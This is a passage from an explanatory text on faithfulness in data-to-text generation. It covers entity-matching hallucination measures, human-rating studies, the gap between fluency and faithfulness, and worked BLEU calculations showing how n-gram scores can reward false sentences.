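The program also checks only the types of claim that Santillana defined in advance. One model had to explain how a driver held off a faster rival for two laps. Its explanation named Verstappen as the driver's teammate and described an effect on the championship, neither of which was in the data it received. Its precision was still perfect because the program didn't check those types of claim.

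### Counting entities

Matching names and dates is a simpler way to estimate both kinds of error. In *Towards Faithfulness in Open Domain Table-to-text Generation from an Entity-centric View*, Liu, Zheng and colleagues (2021) developed two such measures for WikiPerson, a dataset of about 250,000 training pairs. Each pair consists of a table about a person and a description, and the descriptions average 88 tokens.

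The first step is named-entity recognition, in which software finds the people, places, organisations, dates and similar items in a text. Two rules then connect the text with the table:

1. A record matches if its exact value appears in the text.
2. For names of people, places, organisations, works and the like, the software ignores common words such as "the". The record then matches if the remaining words of the entity all occur in its value in the same order, so "Murray" matches "Tom J. Murray".

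The second rule doesn't apply to dates and numbers, so under a literal reading of the rules, "born in 1894" would count as a hallucination if the table gave the full date.

Table record coverage is the average share of a table's records that the text matches. For *N* pairs of table and text, where *p*ⱼ is the share for pair *j*,

$$P_{\text{cover}} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{j=1}^{N} p_j$$

The second measure is the ratio of hallucinated entities. It counts the entities that match no record, *n*ⱼ, and relates them to the length of the text. If *L* is the average length in tokens,

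$$R_{\text{hallu}} = \frac{\sum_{j=1}^{N} n_j}{N \times L}$$

Since *N* × *L* is the total length of all the texts, this is the number of hallucinated entities per token, not their share of all entities, as the name might suggest. BART, fine-tuned on WikiPerson, scored 0.099. Its texts averaged 82 tokens, so they contained an average of about eight entities that the rules did not match to anything in the table.

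To test the measures, Liu, Zheng and colleagues took 100 pairs from the training data and 100 outputs from each of three models. Three annotators decided whether the text covered each record and whether each entity the rules flagged was really a hallucination. The annotators' agreement was substantial (Fleiss' kappa 0.71). The rules matched their majority vote on 95.2% of coverage decisions and 93.7% of hallucination decisions.

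The first figure is less impressive than it looks because, by the rules' own estimates, the texts in such a sample cover about 94% of their records, so a program that always answered "covered" would be nearly as accurate. Finding the few omissions is harder. *Probing Omissions and Distortions* used an automatic detector that found 74% of omissions on WebNLG, and a quarter of the omissions it reported were false alarms.

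The 93.7% measures how often a flagged entity was in fact hallucinated. It doesn't measure how many hallucinations the rules missed, because the annotators checked only flagged entities, a limitation that Liu, Zheng and colleagues acknowledge. A text could say that a politician resigned from a party when the table lists only membership, or that one brother was more successful than another, and the rules would not flag either claim if all the names were in the table. The rules also ignore how entities relate to each other, so a text that swapped a person's dates of birth and death would be scored as having full coverage and no hallucinated entities.

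One of the paper's examples shows that such additions are easy to overlook. The table for Tom J. Murray, an American politician, lists Union University and the year 1914. One model wrote that Murray graduated from the university's law department that year. The table does not mention a law department, yet Liu, Zheng and colleagues describe this text as free of hallucination.

That model was trained with a method designed to reduce hallucination. Its training input included the entities that appeared in the reference text but not in the table, so that it would not learn to invent names. It scored only 0.006 on the entity measure, or about one hallucinated entity in every four texts. But when three annotators marked every hallucinated word in 100 of its texts, they marked 8.1% of the words, or about three per text. Even if each hallucinated entity were several words long, most of these words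 would have to come from errors the measure doesn't detect. The method still clearly reduced hallucination, since the annotators marked 20.9% of the words from ordinary BART.

### Shorter references

The two measures are still useful for studying how hallucination and coverage change together. Liu, Zheng and colleagues noticed that later sentences in the WikiPerson references were more likely to contain hallucinations, so they trained models on only the first three, two or one sentences of each reference and left the test data unchanged. The table gives the results for a Transformer, a type of neural network, trained only on this data.

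| Reference sentences kept | Record coverage | Hallucinated entities per 100 tokens | Average length in tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| all | 89.7% | 9.3 | 63.4 |
| three | 86.9% | 8.0 | 48.2 |
| two | 81.4% | 6.4 | 36.2 |
| one | 71.2% | 4.5 | 25.7 |

The number of hallucinated entities in an average text fell from about six to about one. Shorter texts naturally contain fewer errors, but the rate per token also fell by half. However, coverage fell by 18 percentage points. BART, the strongest of the three models tested, showed the same pattern, with coverage falling from 98% to 75%.

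Coverage fell because the tables still contained all their records while the shortened references mentioned only about two thirds of them, so the models learned to leave records out. In another experiment, Liu, Zheng and colleagues kept the one-sentence references but removed the unmentioned records from the training tables. The Transformer's coverage rose to 86.3%, while its rate of hallucinated entities rose only from 4.5 to 5.4 per 100 tokens. This combination gave nearly the coverage of the three-sentence references with far fewer hallucinated entities.

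Filippova reduced hallucination on WikiBio without losing coverage. The method tags each training example with one of five levels, according to how much of its reference text appears to lack support in the table. The model learns from all the examples, but when it writes new texts it always receives the tag for the least unsupported content. Human raters assessed 200 outputs from each system. The share they considered faithful or mostly faithful rose from 67% to 80%, and the texts still expressed 4.5 table cells on average. A competing system reached 92% but expressed only 4.1 cells, the lowest coverage in the comparison.

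### Systems that say too little

Anders (2021) suggested in *Controlling Hallucination while Generating Text from Structured Data* that language models are either too "talkative" or too "quiet". Human reviewers had found few hallucinations but many omissions in texts from a fine-tuned T5 model.

A team from Dublin City University (DCU) had a similar result at GEM 2024, a shared task in which research teams ran their systems on the same data. Sedoc, Mille and colleagues (2025), in *The 2024 GEM Shared Task on Multilingual Data-to-Text Generation*, report the human ratings. Raters used a scale from 1 to 7 to judge whether each text contained all the information in the input and whether it contained only that information. These are the average scores for English texts about the same kind of data as WebNLG, with 540 texts per system:

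| System | No omissions | No additions |
|---|---|---|
| SaarLST | 5.75 | 5.50 |
| RDFpyrealb | 5.72 | 5.47 |
| DipInfo-UniTo | 5.48 | 5.48 |
| DCU-NLG-PBN | 5.44 | 5.38 |
| DCU-ADAPT-modPB | 5.33 | 5.62 |
| OSU-CompLing | 4.77 | 4.64 |
| DCU-NLG-Small | 4.59 | 4.50 |

The DCU team's entry, DCU-ADAPT-modPB, ranked first for avoiding additions but fifth of seven for avoiding omissions. It was not statistically significantly better than the next three systems on additions, but it was significantly worse than the top two on omissions. Huidrom, Osuji and colleagues (2025), in *DCU-ADAPT-modPB at the GEM'24 Data-to-Text Task*, interpret this as a trade-off between coverage and accuracy, in which systems that restrict generation to prevent hallucination often leave out content.

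The other systems do not fit this explanation very well. SaarLST had the best score for omissions and was statistically tied with the DCU entry on additions, while the two weakest systems came last on both. If omitting more always meant adding less, the systems with the most omissions should have had the fewest additions. The ratings may also partly reflect how well the texts read. On the factual part of the data, raters gave WebNLG's human-written texts 5.14 for omissions, below the DCU entry's 5.42, although the writers had to express every triple.

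The design of the DCU system suggests a more specific cause of omissions. An older model, Flan-T5, first orders the triples and groups them into sentences, and GPT-4 then writes the text from this plan. Huidrom and colleagues inspected the plans and found that Flan-T5 had sometimes dropped triples. They did not measure how often this happened, so it may explain only some of the omissions. Comparing each plan with its input triples would reveal any dropped triples before GPT-4 wrote the text.

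## Why fluent text can be unfaithful

Texts with added or missing facts often read well. Fluency is how natural and grammatical a text is, judged without the input data. *The QCET Taxonomy of Standard Quality Criterion Names and Definitions* (Belz, Mille and Thomson, 2025) describes it as how well a text flows, so that readers take it in without stumbling. The paper distinguishes fluency from readability because a series of very short, repetitive sentences is easy to read but not fluent.

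Their taxonomy sorts 111 criteria partly by what the evaluator needs to see. An evaluator can judge fluency from the text alone, but also needs the input to check faithfulness, for example whether the text adds information. An earlier scheme by Belz, Mille and Howcroft (2020), in *Disentangling the Properties of Human Evaluation Methods*, gives factual accuracy as an example of a third group, which requires an outside source such as a knowledge base.

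Not every paper uses the word this way. One quoted by Belz and colleagues defined fluency as whether text "follows the grammar and accords with the correct logic", which combines two criteria. To interpret a fluency score, readers need to know what the raters were asked and whether they saw the data. *DART* (2020), a dataset of triples and sentences, clearly defines a sentence as fluent if it is natural and grammatical, and as faithful if the input triples support it.

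### Four sentences from one table

The test data of the E2E challenge include this input:

| Name | Type | Customer rating | Near |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clowns | coffee shop | 3 out of 5 | All Bar One |

Here are four sentences about it:

| | Faithful | Unfaithful |
|---|---|---|
| Fluent | Clowns is a coffee shop near All Bar One, and its customers rate it 3 out of 5. | Clowns is a pub near All Bar One, and its customers rate it 3 out of 5. |
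| Clumsy | Clowns coffee shop is, near All Bar One, and customer rating 3 out of 5 it has. | Clowns pub is, near All Bar One, and customer rating 3 out of 5 it has. |

Someone who sees only the sentences can tell the top row from the bottom row, but not the left column from the right. If the data listed Clowns as a pub, the columns would swap and the rows would stay the same. A fluency rating depends only on the text, so it cannot show which sentence the data support.

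The exceptions are errors that make the text itself incoherent, which readers can notice without seeing the data. For example, *Evaluating the State-of-the-Art of End-to-End Natural Language Generation* (2019), a fuller account of the E2E challenge, includes an output about "a family-friendly restaurant that is not family-friendly".

For the Clowns input, a system called Sheff2 wrote "Clowns is a pub near All Bar One." A crowdworker who could see the data gave this 20 points for quality. Two other systems produced a fluent sentence with the correct type, location and rating, and the same worker gave it 100. Other workers, who did not see the data, rated naturalness by judging whether a native speaker could have written the text. Sheff2 came first of 21 systems for naturalness and shared last place for quality.

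In a separate check, workers found that only 26% of Sheff2's outputs matched the data completely, while 62% left something out, 9% added something, and 3% did both. Most of its errors were omissions, which a reader also can't see without the data.

### How training produces fluent errors

Training a model on reference texts means adjusting it to reduce a loss. For one text, the loss is the negative logarithm of the probability formula given earlier:

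$$\mathcal{L} = -\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log P(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1},\ \text{data})$$

The training loss is low when the model gives a high probability to each word in the reference text, whether or not the data support that word.

Suppose that many tables in the training set give no occupation, but their reference texts name one anyway. In 30% of these texts the person is a politician, in 20% a footballer, and in the rest one of many less common occupations. If nothing else in the table helps, the loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match these shares. Always leaving out the occupation would raise the loss, because the references include one. If the trained model generates text about new people like these and picks the most probable occupation, it outputs "politician" every time and is wrong in 70% of cases. The sentences are still fluent, because the model has learned from the references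 how such sentences normally continue.

Divergent references, which say things their data do not support, only partly explain why models hallucinate. Tian, Narayan and colleagues (2019) point out in *Sticking to the Facts* that models also hallucinate when trained on cleaned references. They suggest that a model can learn wrong associations between parts of its training data. If the only Walter in the training texts is a pilot, for example, the model may learn "Walter is a pilot" as a fixed pattern.

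In the networks they studied, each word depends on the input and the words written so far. A mechanism called attention weights the different parts of the input. The preceding words are enough to predict "born" or "is". They can also make a particular occupation likely, even though the occupation should come from the table.

Tian and colleagues give the example of the WikiBio table for Frank Lino, which contains his date and place of birth and a photo caption, "FBI surveillance photo". A standard model wrote that Lino "is an American criminal defense attorney". He was actually a captain in the Bonanno crime family, but the table does not mention either occupation. Tian and colleagues suspect that the model produced the phrase because it sounded fluent. The caption may have contributed, since "FBI" is loosely related to criminal law.

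They turned this idea into a confidence score for each word:

$$C_t = A_t + (1 - A_t)\,P_B(w_t \mid w_1,\dots,w_{t-1})$$

*A*ₜ runs from 0 to 1 and measures how much the input contributed to the word. *P*_B is the probability that a second language model, trained to predict routine wording, gives to the same word. A word gets a high score if it draws on the input or is routine. The table illustrates this with made-up values. Its attention scores are within the ranges Tian and colleagues observed, which were 0.6 to 0.9 for supported words and 0.2 to 0.5 for routine or hallucinated ones.

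| Word | *A*ₜ | *P*_B | *C*ₜ |
|---|---|---|---|
| routine word, such as "born" | 0.3 | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| birthplace copied from the table | 0.8 | 0.01 | 0.80 |
| occupation missing from the table | 0.3 | 0.01 | 0.31 |

Tian and colleagues used the score to make the model learn mainly from high-confidence words and favour them when generating text. The new model ended the sentence about Lino with "is an American." Human raters judged 500 outputs from each system. The method raised the share of faithful sentences from 79.6% to 86.8%, and the share of fully fluent ones from 93.6% to 94.6%.

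This supports their explanation, although the average output also became about two words shorter, so some of the gain may come from including less information. When they applied a version of the method to another model, faithfulness rose by about four points with no loss of coverage, but that result was not statistically significant.

The most fluent system compared, BERT-to-BERT, wrote fully fluent sentences 97.6% of the time and faithful ones 75.0% of the time. Even if all of its less fluent sentences were unfaithful, 22.6% of its sentences would still be both fully fluent and unfaithful. The raters were fairly lenient, because they accepted a statement if either the table or the reference text supported it.

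### Fluent but inaccurate: a study from 2024

The best-known demonstration with prompted models is *Beyond Traditional Benchmarks*, the study by Kasner and Dušek that provided the Nokia example. They wanted data that the models could not have seen in training, so they avoided published test sets. Between November 2023 and January 2024 they downloaded fresh data from five public sources:

- five-day weather outlooks from OpenWeather, for forecasts
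- phone specifications from GSMArena, for product descriptions
- ice-hockey results from RapidAPI, for match reports
- health statistics from Our World in Data, for chart captions
- small knowledge graphs from Wikidata, for descriptions of entities

The test set had 100 inputs from each source and no reference texts, so the evaluators had to compare each output with the data directly. Three open 7-billion-parameter models (Llama 2, Mistral and Zephyr) and OpenAI's GPT-3.5 each generated one text per input, for a total of 2,000 texts.

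One hundred crowdworkers each marked errors word by word in 20 texts. GPT-4 marked the same texts under similar instructions and had to give a reason before naming each error. Kasner and Dušek did not test GPT-4's own writing, because language models tend to favour their own output.

| Model | Texts with an error (crowdworkers) | Texts with an error (GPT-4) | Errors per text (crowdworkers) | Average length in tokens |
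|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 | 85.6% | 94.0% | 3.2 | 84 |
| Mistral | 81.2% | 93.0% | 3.9 | 115 |
| Zephyr | 75.6% | 89.4% | 2.6 | 98 |
| GPT-3.5 | 60.6% | 75.8% | 1.4 | 85 |

Mistral made the most errors per text partly because it wrote the longest texts. It made about 3.4 errors per 100 tokens, while Llama 2 made about 3.8. The type of data mattered more than the choice of open model, with weather forecasts averaging more than eight errors each.

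In preliminary tests, Kasner and Dušek found the vast majority of outputs grammatically and stylistically correct. They did not collect fluency ratings, but the crowdworkers' annotations are consistent with this observation. The crowdworkers used the label "other", which includes bad grammar, in only 6% to 14% of each model's texts.

The error rates in the table include "other" errors, so they slightly overstate how many texts were unfaithful. Even after subtracting every text with an "other" error, at least 64% of the texts from each open model and 54% of those from GPT-3.5 had a contradiction, an uncheckable claim or a misleading statement, although the prompt had emphasised accuracy.

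### What newer models have changed

Newer models make far fewer of these errors, at least with simple data. In 2026 experiments by Kochelka and colleagues, the two largest models averaged 4.90 and 4.96 out of 5 for faithfulness, and the language-model judge flagged hallucinations in under 1% of their outputs. Qwen3.5 9B, which is not much bigger than the models from 2023, averaged 4.84.

A handful of triples is much easier to describe than a five-day forecast, so these figures can't be compared directly with those in the table. But the models Kasner and Dušek tested averaged about one uncheckable statement per text even on small Wikidata graphs, so much of the improvement is probably real. Newer models can also produce faithful text that is less fluent. In Upper Sorbian, the large models kept an average faithfulness of 4.85 while their fluency fell to 3.53.

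Model size alone may not explain the progress. Mahapatra and Garain (2024) compared twelve fine-tuned models from five families in *Impact of Model Size on Fine-tuned LLM Performance in Data-to-Text Generation*. Larger models produced more readable and informative text, but it was sometimes less faithful. This finding is tentative because it is based only on automatic scores.

Fine-tuning does not reliably prevent factual errors. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* (2026) tested small open models on ToTTo, including diffusion models, which build up a text by repeatedly revising it instead of writing one word after another. The models differed in how often they made factual errors and in the kinds they made. Fine-tuning with QLoRA, which saves memory by training only a small set of added weights, did not eliminate the errors. In a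 sample checked by hand, it made the models substitute one entity for another more often. The study left out larger models and those trained to follow instructions, so it provides little evidence about the best current systems.

### Why the two ratings often correlate

Systems that write more fluently often get higher faithfulness ratings too, which might suggest that fluency is a usable substitute for faithfulness. Belz and colleagues noted in 2020 that studies often report correlations of 0.93 to 0.99 between very different criteria, such as readability and similarity of meaning, even when raters judged them separately.

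Weak systems tend to write broken sentences and also get facts wrong, so including a few of them in a comparison can produce a high correlation between fluency and faithfulness. That correlation is little evidence about good systems, which are all fairly fluent. In the comparison by Tian and colleagues, all eight systems wrote fully fluent sentences at least 85% of the time. The correlation between their shares of fluent and faithful sentences, calculated from the published results, is 0.02. The sample is small, and four of the systems were versions of the same method, but there is no sign that the more fluent systems were more faithful.

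Raters can also confuse fluency with faithfulness. *Have Your Text and Use It Too!* (2020) gives the example of a text that says "has a runway length of Shehbaz Sharif". Sharif is a Pakistani politician, so the error is one of content, but it could easily lower a fluency rating. The paper's system also had a higher average fluency rating than the human-written texts on three of four datasets. Fluency ratings do little to distinguish between good systems once they reach this level.

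Research on translation suggests that the relationship between fluency and accuracy can reverse among different versions of the same text. Lim, Vylomova and colleagues (2024), in *Simpson's Paradox and the Accuracy-Fluency Tradeoff in Translation*, examined human ratings of machine translations. Accuracy and fluency had a positive correlation of 0.39 across a whole collection, but the correlation was usually negative among translations of the same passage. This is an example of Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in the combined data disappears or reverses within each group.

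The theoretical argument uses Bayes' rule. For a source text *x* and a translation *y*,

$$\log P(y \mid x) = \log P(x \mid y) + \log P(y) + \text{constant}$$

The first term on the right represents accuracy, since it is high when the translation preserves the content of the source. The second represents fluency. Among good translations of the same source, the left side is roughly constant, so if one term is higher, the other must be lower. Lim and colleagues compare three German translations of "I issued you a refund of the book". The one with the highest fluency score used the ordinary word for "gave" and had the lowest accuracy score. The fluency score was lowest for the most accurate translation, which used a precise but formal verb.

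In data-to-text generation, the equivalent choice is between several possible texts for one table. The two sentences about Frank Lino show how the same conflict can arise, although Lim and colleagues did not study this case. "Is an American" ends a biographical sentence abruptly, and adding "criminal defense attorney" made it sound more natural but also made it false.

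## How BLEU can reward a false sentence

BLEU, the standard automatic score for generated text, measures how many of a text's n-grams (sequences of *n* consecutive words) also occur in one or more reference texts. It comes from machine translation, and its central idea is that a machine translation is better the closer it is to a professional human one (Papineni, Roukos and colleagues, 2002, *Corpus-based Comprehensive and Diagnostic MT Evaluation*). BLEU does not use the input data, so in data-to-text generation the reference text has to stand in for the data.

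### The formula

BLEU starts with four precisions, one for each n-gram length from one word to four. Each is the share of the text's n-grams that match the reference. A text gets credit for an n-gram only as many times as the reference contains it, a rule known as clipping. Without it, a text that repeated the word "of" twenty times would have perfect single-word precision against any reference containing "of". In symbols, with *g* standing for each different n-gram of length *n* in the text,

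$$p_n = \frac{\sum_g \min\big(\text{count}_{\text{text}}(g),\ \text{count}_{\text{ref}}(g)\big)}{\sum_g \text{count}_{\text{text}}(g)}$$

If there are several references, the limit is the highest count in any one of them.

Precision alone would favour very short texts, since a single copied phrase could get full marks. Recall would normally correct this, but *Re-evaluating the Role of Bleu in MT Research* explains that recall is hard to define for several references that use different words. BLEU uses a brevity penalty instead. If *c* is the length of the text and *r* the length of the reference,

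$$\text{BP} = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } c > r \\ e^{\,1-r/c} & \text{if } c \le r \end{cases}$$

The full score, in the form that *BLEU Deconstructed* (2013) gives, is the penalty multiplied by the geometric mean of the four precisions:

$$\text{BLEU} = \text{BP} \times (p_1\, p_2\, p_3\, p_4)^{1/4}$$

The score lies between 0 and 1, although many papers multiply it by 100. Researchers usually add up the matches and lengths over a whole test set before calculating it. The single-sentence scores below only illustrate the formula.

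### One wrong word

According to the data in the previous section, Clowns is a coffee shop, All Bar One is nearby, and customers rate Clowns 3 out of 5. Suppose the reference text is "Clowns is a coffee shop near All Bar One, and customers give it a rating of 3 out of 5." It has 20 words, not counting punctuation. A system outputs the same sentence, except with "1 out of 5" instead of "3 out of 5".

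The wrong word spoils one of the 20 single words, two of the 19 pairs, three of the 18 three-word sequences and four of the 17 four-word sequences. The text is as long as the reference, so there is no brevity penalty:

$$\text{BLEU} = \left(\frac{19}{20} \times \frac{17}{19} \times \frac{15}{18} \times \frac{13}{17}\right)^{1/4} \approx 0.86$$

The table compares this with some other sentences a system might write.

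| Text | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference with "3 out of 10" (false) | 0.95 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.94 | 1 | 0.95 |
| Reference with "1 out of 5" (false) | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.86 |
| Reference with "award" for "give" | 0.95 | 0.89 | 0.83 | 0.76 | 1 | 0.86 |
| "Near All Bar One is a coffee shop called Clowns, which has a customer rating of 3 out of 5." | 0.80 | 0.58 | 0.44 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.50 |
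| "Clowns is a coffee shop near All Bar One." | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| "All Bar One has a coffee shop nearby called Clowns, which customers score three out of five." | 0.59 | 0.31 | 0.13 | 0 | 0.84 | 0 |

Only the first two sentences contradict the data, yet both score at least as high as any of the others. Changing the scale to "out of 10" lowers the score the least because the last word of a sentence belongs to only one n-gram of each length. The final sentence expresses all the data correctly but scores zero because it shares no four-word sequence with the reference, and a geometric mean is zero if any of the values in it is zero. Adding up n-gram counts over a test set hides such zeros, but the sentence still lowers the overall score.

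A single error lowers BLEU even less in longer texts. A copy of a 337-word RotoWire report with one wrong word in the middle would score 0.99, even if that word were the name of the winning team.

### What BLEU would have to assume

A high BLEU score would be good evidence of faithfulness if four assumptions held:

- The reference contains only what the data support.
- The reference contains everything that a good text would mention.
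- Every word matters equally.
- Similar wording means similar claims.

BLEU treats every word as equally important. In the Clowns example, replacing "give" with "award" lowers the score exactly as much as replacing 3 with 1, although only the second change misrepresents the coffee shop.

Similar wording can make different claims, and choosing another n-gram length does not solve this problem. Papineni and colleagues compared BLEU with human ratings of fluency and of adequacy, which is how well a translation preserves the meaning of its source. Shorter n-grams agreed better with adequacy and longer ones with fluency, and single words seemed to predict adequacy best. But matching single words can't detect who did what. The false sentence "The Indiana Pacers defeated the host Boston Celtics 105-99" has exactly the same words as the sports writer's correct one, with the teams swapped. Longer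 n-grams detect the swap, and the two sentences have no four-word sequence in common. But in a full report, the swap would affect only a few of several hundred n-grams.

What we can assume about a reference's content depends on the dataset. Dhingra and colleagues call a reference divergent if it contains information that its table does not support or leaves out useful information that the table contains. Their annotators judged, by majority vote, that 62% of WikiBio references add information that is not in the table.

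The reference for the drummer Michael Dahlquist, whose dates were discussed earlier, gives his name and dates and then says that he "was a drummer in the Seattle band Silkworm". The table includes his occupation and his birthplace, Seattle, but no band. Dhingra and colleagues made up three alternative texts that differ from the reference only after the word "drummer". Counting punctuation marks as words reproduces their published BLEU scores:

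| Words after "was a drummer" | *p*₁ | *p*₂ | *p*₃ | *p*₄ | BP | BLEU |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "in the California band Grateful Dead" | 20/23 | 17/22 | 16/21 | 15/20 | 1 | 0.79 |
| "from Seattle, Washington" | 18/21 | 15/20 | 14/19 | 13/18 | 0.95 | 0.73 |
| none | 17/17 | 15/16 | 14/15 | 13/14 | 0.75 | 0.71 |

The sentence with the invented band scores highest. Its words "in the" and "band" match the reference, as they would in almost any sentence that put a musician in a band, and it is long enough to avoid the brevity penalty. The shortest text would score 0.95 without that penalty, but it loses a quarter of its score because the reference is longer, with extra words that could not be derived from the input data.

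The text with the birthplace is the most informative of the three, and the input data support everything it says. "Seattle" counts only as a single-word match, because the reference uses it to describe the band. The comma before "Washington" doesn't count as a match, because the reference has only two commas and the commas in the dates already match both.

Only a text that named Silkworm could score 1, and that text would contain a hallucination by the definition used here. Most of the dataset has the same problem. In *Controlling Hallucinations at Word Level in Data-to-Text Generation* (Rebuffel, Roberti et al., 2021), human annotators judged only 32% of the WikiBio references they saw to be factual with respect to the table. A system that copied every reference word for word would get a perfect BLEU score, but only about a third of its outputs would be faithful to the table.

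Removing the references with unsupported content does not fully solve the problem, because the remaining ones may say too little. When Dhingra and colleagues used only references that the table supported, BLEU was worse at ranking similar systems. These references left out much of the table, so BLEU penalised systems for mentioning more of it, while human judges did not.

### Accurate systems with low scores

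In the RotoWire results of Wiseman and colleagues, the template was more accurate than the best neural model but had a lower BLEU score. Their extractor matched 99.3% of the template's facts with the data, compared with 71.8% of the neural model's. On BLEU's scale of 0 to 100, the template scored 6.8 and the neural model scored 14.5.

The template probably scored badly mainly because of its wording. It described six players in a row with the same sentence and different numbers, which no sports writer does. Its choice of facts probably mattered less. According to the extractor, it included 65% of the facts in the sports writers' reports, while the neural model included only 27%. The template also mentioned far more facts, about 50 per report compared with 13, but the share that also appeared in the sports writers' reports was similar, at 19% for the template and 22% for the neural model.

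A newspaper might reasonably prefer livelier reports, but the best neural model made false statements. After reporting that the Utah Jazz had beaten the Houston Rockets in Salt Lake City, it said the Rockets had won "in front of their home crowd". That phrase is common in sports reporting, so it could easily match part of a reference. Wiseman and colleagues concluded that BLEU mainly rewards fluency and does not show whether a report captures the most important information.

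Among the neural models, however, BLEU was more informative. The most accurate one also had the highest BLEU score, and Wiseman and colleagues thought its better accuracy might be why. The other two models tested on the final data were almost equally accurate, at 61.2% and 60.3%, but their BLEU scores were 10.9 and 13.0. BLEU was most misleading when used to compare systems that worked in completely different ways.

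BLEU can also mislead in comparisons between neural models. Rebuffel and colleagues compared five on WikiBio. A program estimated the share of hallucinated words in each model's texts from how often words occurred together with particular table entries in the dataset. Annotators also judged whether texts from three of the models were entirely factual.

| Text from | BLEU | Words flagged as hallucinated | Texts judged factual |
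|---|---|---|---|
| hierarchical model | 45.1 | 10.1% | 55.0% |
| standard model | 41.8 | 4.2% | not rated |
| multi-branch model | 41.6 | 1.4% | 76.6% |
| unsupervised-branch model | 35.2 | 8.0% | not rated |
| standard model, filtered training data | 34.7 | 0.7% | 86.1% |
| human-written references | not applicable | 23.8% | 32.0% |

The model with the best BLEU score hallucinated most, by both measures. It wrote that the historian Wayne Dynes was a professor of history at the University of Texas at Austin, although the table lists no university or city.

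A low BLEU score does not indicate faithfulness either. The two lowest-scoring models differ by half a BLEU point, but one has more than ten times as many flagged words as the other. When tested against human labels, the program that flagged the words found only about 60% of hallucinated words, and about a fifth of its flags were wrong. But errors of this size are unlikely to account for a tenfold difference, and human raters ranked the three models they judged in the same order as the program did.

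Rebuffel and colleagues' own multi-branch model allows a more direct test. It combines three networks: during training, one is active for words that the table appears to support, another for words it appears not to support, and the third for all words. Users can then choose how much weight each network has when the model generates text. When the unsupported-word network had no weight, BLEU was 38.9. Shifting a little weight to it from the supported-word network raised BLEU to 41.6, and shifting a little more raised it to 42.7. Over the same range, the precision part of PARENT, a score that also uses the table, fell from 80% to 73%. With still more weight on the unsupported-word network, the texts became poor and BLEU fell sharply too.

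The human ratings reported by Filippova show the same pattern. The system with the highest BLEU score in that comparison, 45.4, had the lowest share of fully faithful sentences, 41%. The system with the highest share, 76%, had a BLEU score of 36.5. It was an alternative version of Filippova's own method that estimated unsupported content in the training references by looking for words missing from the table.

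### Examples in a prompt

These models are old, but the problem does not depend on their design. *A Diagnostic Study of Faithfulness in Diffusion Language Models for Table-to-Text Generation* tested LLaDA, a diffusion model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 tables from ToTTo. The prompt contained zero to ten worked examples with tables similar to the new one. The study measured BLEU and entailment, an automatic estimate of the probability that the table supports the text.

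| Examples in the prompt | BLEU | Entailment |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.3 | 0.78 |
| 1 | 21.5 | 0.62 |
| 3 | 21.8 | 0.62 |
| 5 | 22.0 | 0.52 |
| 10 | 20.7 | 0.57 |

With five examples, BLEU had almost doubled and entailment had fallen by a third. Someone choosing the prompt by BLEU score would have picked the one with the lowest entailment. A fine-tuned version of LLaDA reached the study's highest BLEU score, 24.2, with one example, but its entailment was only 0.36. In a comparison of individual sentences, the drop in entailment from fine-tuning was statistically significant, but the improvement in BLEU was not.

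ToTTo's annotators had removed unsupported material from its reference texts, but references could still diverge from the input because the researchers gave the models only the highlighted cells, without the rest of the table or its page. One input consisted of a year (2016), a film title (*Kids in Love*) and a role (Evelyn). The reference was "Alma Jodorowsky had the role of Evelyn in the 2016 film Kids in Love." It was faithful to the full data but diverged from the input, which did not include the actor's name. LLaDA named Maisie Williams instead, and the fine-tuned version named Colin Hanks.

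BLEU penalizes such a guess only slightly. A system that copied the reference but replaced Alma Jodorowsky with Maisie Williams would score 0.84. "Evelyn is a role in the 2016 film Kids in Love", which contains everything in the input and nothing else, would score 0.46.

The examples in the prompt probably showed the model how long ToTTo sentences are and how they are usually worded, which would raise BLEU. Examples about similar tables may also have named people who were missing from their inputs, and so shown the model that a good description includes a name. This explanation would fit the results, including the large jump in BLEU after one example, but the study did not test it.

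### How divergent references teach models to hallucinate

Fine-tuning has a similar effect on a larger scale, because a model trained on references that regularly add a certain kind of fact learns to add that kind of fact too.

In WikiBio, for example, the reference for the cyclist Kian Emadi gives a date of birth and a nationality that are missing from the table. From this pair, a model can learn only that a date belongs after the name, not where the date came from.

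Liu, Zheng and colleagues found a similar case in WikiPerson. A fine-tuned BART model wrote that the politician Tom Murray was buried in Oakwood Cemetery in Jackson, Tennessee. The table has no burial place, and Murray was buried in a different cemetery. They take the mistake as evidence that the model was imitating unsupported content in the training references rather than recalling a fact from pretraining. One example can't rule out faulty recall, but the model most likely learned to mention a cemetery from those references.

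Their data-selection experiment provides much stronger evidence, because it changed the references while keeping the model and the amount of data the same. They ranked the training examples by how many entities in each reference had no match in the table, relative to the reference's length. They then trained BART on the cleanest 5% or 10% of the examples and on random samples of the same size.

| Training examples | Hallucinated entities per 100 tokens | Record coverage | Average length in tokens | BLEU |
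|---|---|---|---|---|
| random 5% | 9.4 | 98.4% | 61.7 | 26.8 |
| cleanest 5% | 1.8 | 98.9% | 46.7 | 11.8 |
| random 10% | 9.6 | 98.6% | 62.2 | 26.8 |
| cleanest 10% | 2.0 | 99.2% | 56.7 | 12.5 |

Training on the cleanest examples cut the rate of hallucinated entities by about four fifths. Coverage did not fall, so the model did not reduce errors by omitting records from the table. But BLEU fell by more than half, so a researcher who looked only at BLEU would have concluded that the clean data had made the model much worse.

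Length explains some of the drop. The texts in the dataset average 88 tokens, and if the test references are about that long, the larger brevity penalty accounts for roughly half of the difference between the two 5% models. The 10% models' texts were nearly equal in length, so most of the difference between those models must come from fewer matching n-grams.

Liu, Zheng and colleagues also used the measure of hallucinated entities to select the training data, so it is not independent of the experiment. It also misses errors that don't involve an unmatched name, date or similar item. The true reduction in hallucination was therefore probably smaller than four fifths, though the drop from 9.4 to 1.8 is large enough to allow for many such errors.

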